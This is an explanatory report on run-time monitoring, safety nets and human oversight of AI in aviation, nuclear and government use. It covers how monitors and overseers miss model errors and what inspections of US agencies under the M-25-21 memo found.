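*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most run-time checks deal with safety matters, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and don't consider whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. An aircraft could therefore pass such checks even if it halted on every taxiway.

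In June 2026, the FAA published *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, the final report of a three-year project on assurance. The report assesses run-time assurance together with contingency management (what an aircraft does when something goes wrong) as ways to reduce risk. It concludes that safe use of AI in critical systems still requires significant advances in assurance and certification. Its recommendations include new AI-specific standards and more research on real-time monitoring. The project ended in September 2024, so the report covers little work since then.

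### What a monitor can watch

In its study for the UK nuclear regulator, Adelard distinguishes monitors by what they check:

| Monitor | What it checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether the inputs fall within the approved conditions | A detector that learns from the model's training data can have the same gaps as the model |
| Health | Signs of uncertainty inside the model, such as a confidence score | It usually depends on the model it is judging |
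| Behaviour | Whether the outputs stay within fixed limits | Tight limits remove much of the benefit of using AI |

Adelard advises against relying heavily on software that detects unfamiliar inputs, and against reading a confidence score as a probability. Changing the surroundings can be easier than using software to check each input. For example, if a robot's camera needs good light, the site can install lamps and a light meter.

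Behaviour monitors, such as a fence that keeps a vehicle inside a permitted area or an interlock that stops a valve from opening too far, are the closest to Simplex. Adelard wants normal operation to stay inside both the region where the system is safe and the region where it works well, because a robot that never moves is safe but useless. Engineers can often derive the safe region from an analysis of hazards, but the region where a learned model works well may have gaps that testing misses.

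Some tasks avoid this problem because conventional software can check each answer before anyone uses it. If a model proposes designs for a component and a trusted simulation rejects the bad ones, the model can be wrong most of the time and still be useful.

### Safety nets

Engineers who have a complete list of right answers can correct a network's known mistakes in advance. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) does this for two simplified collision-avoidance systems, HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents. Both were inspired by early versions of ACAS Xu and its relative for piloted aircraft. A version of ACAS X that looks up all its advice in a table needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, while a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes.

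The researchers first train networks to reproduce the table. They then run the networks on every entry and store the entries the networks get wrong, with their correct values, in a much smaller table called the safety net. In flight, the system rounds the situation to the nearest entry and uses the stored value if that entry is in the safety net. Otherwise, it uses the network's output. The combination therefore matches the original table on every entry, however inaccurate the network is, but a less accurate network needs a larger safety net.

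| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Entries in the safety net | about 7,500 | about 814,000 |
| Memory for the networks | 3.2 megabytes | 1.4 megabytes |
| Memory for the safety net | 1.5 megabytes | 221 megabytes |

Both systems would fit on the flight computer. The researchers trained and tested the networks on the whole table. This is harmless here because the networks are meant to memorise the table, though it would normally be a serious mistake. They argue that it also satisfies EASA's objective on generalisation bounds, since the error over the table is exactly zero.

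The guarantee holds for the table's entries, but real aircraft are usually somewhere between them. The HCAS table has 41 directions to the other aircraft, about nine degrees apart on average, and the guarantee doesn't show that the nearest entry's advice is right for a direction in between. An earlier version of the method used verifiers to check agreement over 304,000 regions instead of single points, but only for one pair of speeds and one moment in the encounter.

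Christensen and colleagues also warn that HCAS and VCAS are much simpler than the real systems. HCAS assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. To cover the full range of conditions at similar spacing, ACAS Xu would need about 1.2 billion entries for each network, so a certified safety net would be considerably larger.

The method can't correct a mistake in the original table, and it doesn't apply where no complete table exists. The customs agency could save every image its model has misclassified, but no future container will produce exactly the same image.

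### When the model and the monitor fail together

For models without such a table, the value of a monitor depends on how many of the model's failures it misses:

*P*(system fails) = *P*(model fails) × *P*(monitor misses it, given that the model fails)

Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when it has to act. If the monitor misses 1% of those failures, 1 in 100,000 demands ends in an unsafe action. If the monitor tends to fail on the same inputs as the model and misses 30% of the failures, 30 in 100,000 demands end in an unsafe action.

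The same monitor can miss 1% of unsafe commands in testing and 30% of those the model issues in use. Suppose it catches every unsafe command by day but misses a third of them at night, and 3% of operations take place at night. Testers who spread unsafe commands evenly over all operations will find that it misses 3% × ⅓ = 1%. But if 90% of the model's own failures happen at night, it misses 90% × ⅓ = 30% of those. Although the test result is accurate, multiplying it by the model's failure rate would understate how often unsafe commands get past the monitor by a factor of 30.

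*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) studies a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after landing. The FAA sponsored the research, but it isn't FAA policy. The design has three cameras, each with its own network and input filter. On simulated images, a network trained on all lighting conditions had a squared error of 15.7 at night, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under cloud. Three copies of that network, given images of the same dark runway, would probably err together.

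*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or sensors for this reason. GPS and inertial sensors work as well in the dark as in daylight, so in the taxiing example they are better checks on a camera network than a second program that has to detect the painted line.

Establishing independence by testing alone takes many tests. Under the zero-failure rule, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of the model's failures only after it has caught 299 in a row. A model that fails once in 1,000 demands takes about 299,000 demands to produce that many failures, roughly the number needed to test the whole system directly for 1 failure in 100,000. A monitor therefore reduces the amount of testing only if engineers have another reason to trust it, such as a proof or a different physical principle. They can also plant failures, as the Collins team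 did, but planted failures may be easier to catch than the model's own.

### Missing fallbacks, unclear limits and false alarms

Stopping is an option for a taxiing aircraft but not for one in flight. Adelard thinks a conventional backup is unlikely to be possible for most AI systems, because an agency that had one would probably have used it in the first place. Without a backup, control would usually pass to a person. In 2020 AVSI, an aerospace research body, listed as an open question the conditions under which Simplex cannot work, and Cofer asked whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the model.

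For a benefit claim, even the safe region is hard to define. Simple rules can block a payment above the legal maximum, or a change of bank details that no caseworker has confirmed. But a model that refuses an eligible claimant breaks neither rule, and a monitor could detect the mistake only by deciding the claim itself. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), on AI changes to cloud computing systems, makes the same distinction between run-time shields, which usually enforce formally stated limits, and checks on meaning, which remain probabilistic. The benefits office also has no harmless fallback, because refusing, paying and waiting can each be the wrong decision.

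False alarms are a problem even when the limits are clear. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 demands, and a monitor catches 99% of those failures but wrongly intervenes in 1% of the other cases. In 100,000 demands, the monitor stops 99 failures and interrupts the system needlessly 999 times. About ten needless stops for each useful one may be tolerable for a cleaning robot, but on a busy runway each stop is also a hazard. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using automation. Staff may therefore switch off the monitor and lose its protection against real failures.

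### People as monitors

Many agencies rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes. Adelard describes arrangements in which the AI acts only on request, a person approves all or the main decisions, or a person supervises and steps in when necessary. It considers approval by a person the most realistic for nuclear sites. Under any of these arrangements, the agency has to ask how many of the model's errors the person misses, as it would for any other monitor.

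*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with advice they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Ratings correct with right advice | Ratings correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
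| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A monitor that missed errors as often as the most experienced group did would let through more than half of them. The figure can't be applied directly to a hospital, because the AI was simulated and 30% of its later advice was wrong. Rarer errors might be harder to catch, though. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research showing that people detect a signal less often as it becomes rarer and as they watch for longer.

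Over-reliance on AI varies a great deal between studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found it in nine studies but not in four others, and the effect was weaker when experts did tasks from their own work. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although they reported less trust in them. The same paper cites a study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI.

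An AI can also improve people's average accuracy while making them worse at catching its errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, the accuracy of people reading X-rays rose 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell 4.8 points when it was wrong. This result supports using the AI as an assistant, but not relying on the reader as a safeguard against its errors.

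Warnings don't seem to be enough to stop people from following a model's wrong advice. The EU AI Act calls for overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on a system, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. But *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable. Recognising the right answer may not prevent this either. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists who had classified a breast image correctly still changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of cases.

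*Trusting the Tool* reports that people do better when they decide before seeing the AI's answer. They also do better when the answer is easy to check, as in the maze experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work. If an agency's staff can approve a decision with one click but must fill in a form to reject it, the agency is encouraging them to approve.

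Seeing an AI agent fail may make people check its work more carefully, but not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. Right after a visible failure, they resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. The numbers are small, and the paper calls the evidence suggestive. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident, so an agency can't rely on asking overseers how well they are doing.

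The benefits office could measure how often caseworkers catch wrong recommendations by adding 100 deliberately wrong ones to their queues over a few months. It would correct any that caseworkers missed before anyone acted on them. More frequent errors may also help caseworkers stay alert.

Oversight takes staff time, and a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how much. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. At those rates, an office that receives 1,000 letters a day would have to review 96 more of them each day with the first system than with the second.

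Agencies also have to choose which cases staff review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of SNAP, the US food assistance programme, in which an AI flags possible payment errors and staff correct them. If the AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and staff correct 80% of those, they fix 64% of detectable errors. When staff reviewed only flagged cases, only 21 jurisdictions reached the target error rate even if the AI flagged every detectable error, because there were some kinds of error it could not detect. When staff also did ordinary reviews of other cases, 25 jurisdictions reached the target with an AI that flagged 60% of detectable errors.

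## What inspections of government AI found in practice

Since April 2026, US federal agencies have had to combine human oversight of their most consequential AI with six other safeguards. The White House budget office (OMB) set these requirements in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21. Journalists and government auditors have since examined how agencies responded.

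Inspections of government AI found two problems. Some agencies had not finished their reviews or had no record of them. Others had collected figures that could not show whether the AI worked. More staff and firmer deadlines can fix the first problem, but to fix the second, agencies need to collect different evidence.

### What M-25-21 requires

AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on rights or safety. A use can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision. OMB lists categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

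For each high-impact use, the agency must adopt seven practices:

| Practice | What the agency must do | Evidence it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Run tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes | Behaviour on the test cases |
| Impact assessment | Describe the purpose, benefits, data, risks and costs; get an independent review and a signature | Documents |
| Monitoring | Test the AI in service and have people review it periodically, where feasible | Behaviour in service |
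| Operator training | Train and assess the staff who act on the output | Training records, and perhaps a measure of how well staff interpret the output |
| Human oversight | Make suitable people accountable and able to intervene, with a fail-safe where practicable | A description of the arrangement |
| Appeals | Offer the people affected a timely human review, where appropriate | Corrected decisions, for people who appeal |
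| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate | Complaints and suggestions |

Only testing and monitoring are designed to produce evidence about a model's behaviour, though appeals can add some. If a benefits office reverses 30 refusals on appeal, it has found 30 errors, but it can't calculate an error rate from them because some claimants who were wrongly refused never appealed.

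An agency that can't see inside a supplier's model must still test it, either by querying it or by giving the supplier test cases and getting the results back. The first method is better because in the second the supplier sees the test cases and runs the test.

The independent reviewer works for the agency but took no part in developing the AI. The reviewer looks for gaps in the impact assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must see the reviewer's comments. OMB does not require the reviewer to rerun any tests, so a reviewer could approve a thorough assessment of a model that does badly on cases nobody tested.

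None of the seven practices sets a maximum error rate. Agencies must be ready to stop using AI that does not perform "at an appropriate level", but each agency decides what that level is. This is sensible, since a single limit could hardly suit both a medical device and a program that sorts documents. But an agency can therefore comply with every practice and still use a model that makes many mistakes, as long as an official accepts the risk.

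Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the practices, and had to stop using any high-impact AI that did not follow them. However, a chief AI officer can exempt a pilot of limited size and duration, or waive a practice that would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days of granting it and, where the law allows, publish a summary. These requirements are in addition to the security authorisation that federal systems already need.

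### The April 2026 deadline

Reporters contacted 28 agencies for FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The answers and the agencies' public inventories showed very uneven progress:

| Agency | High-impact AI | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs (VA) | 90 deployed uses, including help with reviewing colonoscopies and breast exams | Completed all the compliance entries; retired four uses or moved them back to pre-deployment |
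| Labor | One, which removes personal information | Reported that all the practices were in place |
| NASA | One | Had not finished its monitoring procedures or completed an independent review |
| State | Two, after it retired a third | Had some of the practices in place; gave no information about appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | One deployed use | Had not met all the requirements; relabelled a records system as not high-impact |
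| Energy | No deployed uses, after relabelling | Relabelled two uses, both Microsoft Copilot products, as not high-impact |
| General Services Administration (GSA) | Unknown | Published an inventory without risk levels |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Unknown or out of date | Published no update |

A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact use of AI had the proper guardrails, but NASA's own inventory listed unfinished work on two of the required practices. NASA knows how to run a review, so the unfinished work is more likely due to priorities than to a lack of expertise.

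VA had the most to do and reported the most complete results. Its inventory has nine compliance entries for each of 90 uses, or 810 in total. An entry confirming that VA tested the colonoscopy tool is useful, but patients would also want to know how many growths the tool misses. VA's withdrawal of four uses is better evidence that the deadline had an effect, though the change in the inventory doesn't show whether those tools performed badly or merely lacked paperwork.

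Outsiders can't tell whether agencies that published nothing carried out the reviews. This matters most at Homeland Security, whose agents use the Mobile Fortify app to photograph people and match them against a database. The department had been operating under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept this as an excuse because agencies had known about the deadline for a year. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that the previous administration had introduced similar requirements in March 2024.

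Few agencies used waivers. The Energy Department waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos that it had classed as not high-impact. M-25-21 doesn't require an independent review for such tools, so the waiver suggests that officials were unsure which rules applied.

The Transportation Department was still catching up in August. DOT's *U.S. Department of Transportation Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) is dated 26 August, but its effective date still reads "JULY XX, 2026". It gives the department's divisions up to six months to list the AI they already use. If that period began in August, some lists could arrive in February 2027, more than ten months after OMB's deadline. A division can also request a waiver from the policy for a "compelling business reason", which sounds easier to meet than OMB's test.

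Under the same policy, the department deletes prompts and outputs from generative AI after seven days. Staff must first move any official records to another system. Deletion protects privacy, but it could make monitoring harder. If a member of the public complains two weeks later about something an AI wrote, and nobody classified the exchange as a record, investigators will have nothing to examine.

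### When a use is no longer high-impact

Relabelling a use can be correct. Staff usually use an office assistant such as Copilot to write emails and summarise meetings, which doesn't determine anyone's rights. But its output becomes a principal basis for a decision if a caseworker pastes in a claimant's file, asks whether to refuse the claim, and follows the answer. The right label depends on how staff use the output, which an inventory doesn't record.

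On 27 August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the federal government, advised agencies on which uses of AI are high-impact. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, OPM generally does not count four uses as high-impact: writing material for job announcements, supporting the evaluation of applicants, checking quality before a job offer, and analysing hiring programmes as a whole. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) focuses on applicant evaluation and pre-offer quality checks, which would probably not be subject to the stricter risk management required for high-impact uses.

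According to OPM, AI may extract and summarise information from a résumé without being a principal basis for the decision, provided the official independently reviews the applicant's records and decides on that basis. If the official only ratifies the AI's output, the use is high-impact. This is a better test than asking whether a person was involved, because that would also count a person who approves everything.

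It is hard to tell which of these officials review applications independently. Someone who has to decide 200 applications in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, and will probably rely on the summary. An agency could test this by preparing 50 summaries that each leave out a qualification clearly stated in the application, then counting how many of the omissions officials notice before any decision takes effect. Noticing 45 would be good evidence of independent review, but if they notice only ten, the agency should treat this use of AI as high-impact.

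Some agencies may not have enough staff for independent review. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reported this view from an IT official at the Agriculture Department in October. If officials no longer have time to read the records, OPM's condition is no longer met and the hiring tools become high-impact. The agency would then have to carry out seven more practices with fewer people.

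### Five models that choose tax returns

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) examined five high-impact AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. All five were in service and helped the IRS choose which cases to work on. Executive Gov (2026) summarises what the inspectors found:

| Record | Number of uses that had it |
|---|---|
| Impact assessment written under M-25-21 | 0 of 5 |
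| Impact assessment written under earlier guidance | 3 of 5 |
| Records of data-quality testing | 1 of 5 |

The data may have been tested even though the test records are missing. Program managers and data scientists told the inspectors that their teams had checked the data and judged it fit for use. According to the report, quoted in FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, managers "did not prioritize documenting or standardizing baseline procedures". The checks may have been good, but without a record an independent reviewer can't repeat them or notice what they left out. IRS policy calls for independent reviews of all high-impact uses.

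According to the inspectors' report, the five models take data from the agency's Compliance Data Warehouse. The warehouse's internal web page advises staff not to use its data in place of the source systems for operational decisions, and choosing which taxpayers to examine looks like an operational decision. The data may still be suitable for this purpose, but the agency should have recorded why.

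The IRS accepted both of TIGTA's recommendations. In its reply of 21 September, it promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline. It also reported that it had introduced standard data-quality procedures on 13 July. Managers told the inspectors that, as of July, they had received no guidance from the Treasury on how to carry out M-25-21, issued 15 months earlier.

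When the IRS finishes this work, the five files will be complete, but they may still not show whether the models choose the right returns. Accounting Today's *IRS leveraging AI for audits amid layoffs* describes an earlier TIGTA review that dealt with this question more directly. The IRS had begun to select returns with models trained on current tax return data instead of relying on past audit results. The inspectors thought the IRS should use audit results, when available, to monitor and improve the models.

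An audit gives something close to a correct answer, because it shows whether the taxpayer owed more. Suppose the IRS audits 100 returns that a model selected, and 60 of them lead to a change in tax. The IRS can use that 60% rate to judge how often the model's selections are worthwhile and to compare the model with an older method. To learn how many serious errors the model missed, it would also have to audit a random sample of the other returns, as with the unopened containers at the port.

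### Too few people to carry out reviews

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the IRS's capacity to manage AI. It concluded that staff cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled employees to support or develop new AI tools, and that the IRS had no plan for filling the gaps.

The IRS research unit that oversees the agency's AI inventory lost 63 people who had worked on AI at least part of the time, according to FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency’s ‘AI efforts will not succeed,’ GAO says* (2026). The chief technology officer's AI team lost half its staff, and the officer then paused or stopped supporting 10 of the team's 11 projects. The procurement office shrank by more than 40%. About 80% of the agency's AI uses involved contractors, so the procurement cuts could also delay contract changes,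 including any new testing rights the IRS might want.

An agency can only review the AI it knows about. GAO counted 126 active uses in the IRS inventory in June 2025, of which 65 were missing from the public version because they were sensitive or exempt research projects. More than a quarter of the entries gave no information about expected benefits, and the inventory left out tools that support criminal investigations (Collins, 2026, *GAO Report Reveals Gaps in IRS AI Workforce Planning, Inventory Management*). By December the inventory had grown to 225 uses, though some of the increase may come from better counting. The number of people available to check those uses had fallen.

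Losing staff can also leave a review without the evidence it needs. IRS officials told GAO that a smaller enforcement staff would carry out fewer audits and so collect less data for training models. One official thought the agency might shelve a model that flags returns for audit, because nobody would be left to audit them. Fewer audits also mean fewer audit results to compare with the model's selections. An agency that plans to replace auditors with AI should therefore decide how many auditors it needs to keep to check the AI.

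### Figures that answer a different question

TIGTA also examined the chatbots that answer taxpayers' questions and found their performance data unreliable, which limits the IRS's ability to tell whether they work (Bramwell, 2026, *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*). *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* (Cohn, 2026) adds that incorrect answers could lead taxpayers to file incorrect returns. Even regular reviews of these data might not show the IRS how often the chatbots mislead people.

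Tax specialists could test the chatbots directly, with fairly little work, by checking their answers to a random sample of real questions. Under the zero-failure rule, 299 answers without an error would be enough to claim an error rate below 1%. If the specialists found errors, the IRS would know which topics to fix first.

Even reliable figures can give the wrong impression if they count the wrong thing. VA reported that its decisions on veterans' benefits were 94% accurate by issue but only 83% accurate by claim, according to FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026). A claim can contain several issues, such as a back injury and hearing loss, and one mistake makes the whole claim wrong. If every claim had three issues and the errors were independent, 94% accuracy by issue would give

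0.94³ ≈ 83%

accuracy by claim. The two reported figures are therefore quite compatible. A manager who wants to know how many separate decisions need correcting should look at the first, but a veteran who wants to know the chance of a fully correct decision should look at the second.

Neither figure measures the effect of AI alone. VA's automated decision support helped reduce the average processing time from 141 days to 81, but people and software both contribute to handling a claim. To find out whether the software makes decisions better or worse, VA would have to compare similar claims processed with and without it.

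FedTech reports that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) recovered or saved $14 for every $1 it spent on fraud prevention in the 2024 financial year. CMS receives 4 to 5 million claims a day and runs about 250 models on them. It has roughly 500 fraud investigators, or one for every 8,000 to 10,000 daily claims, so they concentrate on the cases that look most suspicious. The $14 return is a good reason to keep the programme, but it does not measure the fraud that none of the models flags.

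### Testing military AI quickly

M-25-21 does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, and OMB excuses the Defense Department from publishing an inventory of its AI. Outsiders therefore know much less about how well the department follows its own rules.

The department's chief AI office divides testing into four areas: the model alone, the system that contains it, the way people work with that system, and its use under operational conditions. This division is useful because a model can do well in the first area and fail in the last. For example, a model that recognises vehicles in clear photographs may not help a tired operator with a poor data connection.

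Congress created a separate office for operational testing in 1983 to have someone outside the armed services judge whether new weapons worked. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size. The department's AI strategy of January 2026 set a goal of deploying the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

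There are good arguments for speed. Delay can lead to deaths if soldiers have to use worse tools than their opponents, and some problems appear only once a system is in use. A long test can also be out of date by the time it ends, because the supplier has released another version.

The case for independent testing is the same as for independent verification elsewhere. The armed services want the equipment they asked for and programme managers want to meet their deadlines, so both have an interest in a system passing its tests. But a small outside office has to choose which systems to examine. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) describes a wider problem, which is that the most advanced AI is exposing the limits of current testing.

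The effect of a 30-day target depends on how hard each test is to run. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need 2,995 independent trials without a failure, or about 100 a day for 30 days. A small team with known correct answers could manage this for a program that summarises documents. For a program that helps to identify targets, a realistic trial may need aircraft, crews and a test range, and running 100 a day would be impossible. It would make sense to apply the 30-day target to the first kind of system and base the schedule for the second on how long it takes to gather the evidence.

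### Shared testing in the United States and Britain

Agencies that lack specialists could use shared ones. In March 2026, GSA, which buys goods and services for the whole federal government, announced that it would work with NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate AI before agencies use it. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that the centre will help GSA evaluate advanced models, choose and interpret benchmarks, and run hands-on tests in real federal work. The tests will support USAi, a platform where agencies can try different models. GSA and NIST also plan to write guidelines and checklists for other agencies.

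One careful central test of a popular model is better than 30 hurried ones, and specialists can look for weaknesses that a small agency wouldn't think of. But a central test doesn't show how well the model works for a particular agency's use. A model that writes excellent summaries of contracts may still send letters about bereavement to the wrong team. Each agency would have to add tests on its own cases, and the plan for hands-on work could help most with those.

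Agencies also need to know what the central tests covered. GSA did not answer FedScoop's questions about its current methods, its scoring or whether it would publish the results. Without these details, an agency might treat a model's presence on the platform as proof that the model suits the agency's purpose. GSA has also drafted a contract clause that would give the government the right to test suppliers' models for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". This right would be valuable, especially for agencies that can't see a model's weights, but the last category will be hard to score unless GSA defines it precisely.

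Britain's testing framework for government departments, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, separates testing the whole system from evaluating the model inside it. It lists 21 qualities, from fairness to ease of maintenance, and shows when in a project to check each one. Teams set targets for accuracy and error rates at the planning stage and must retest a model whenever it changes.

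The framework addresses several of the weaknesses that inspectors found in the United States. It calls for records of the data's origins and known limitations, which would have been hard to produce for four of the five IRS models. It also calls for teams to compare error rates between groups. One of its examples is a model that misses 5% of cases in one group and 9% in another, a difference that an overall score would not show.

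However, the framework describes itself as "not a checklist or a rigid standard", and departments may adapt it. This flexibility is reasonable because the framework covers everything from simple rules to autonomous agents. But two departments could follow it, one setting a target of 80% and the other 95% for similar models, and both record a pass. An official who reads "passed" should therefore ask what the target was, why it was chosen, how many test cases were used and where they came from.
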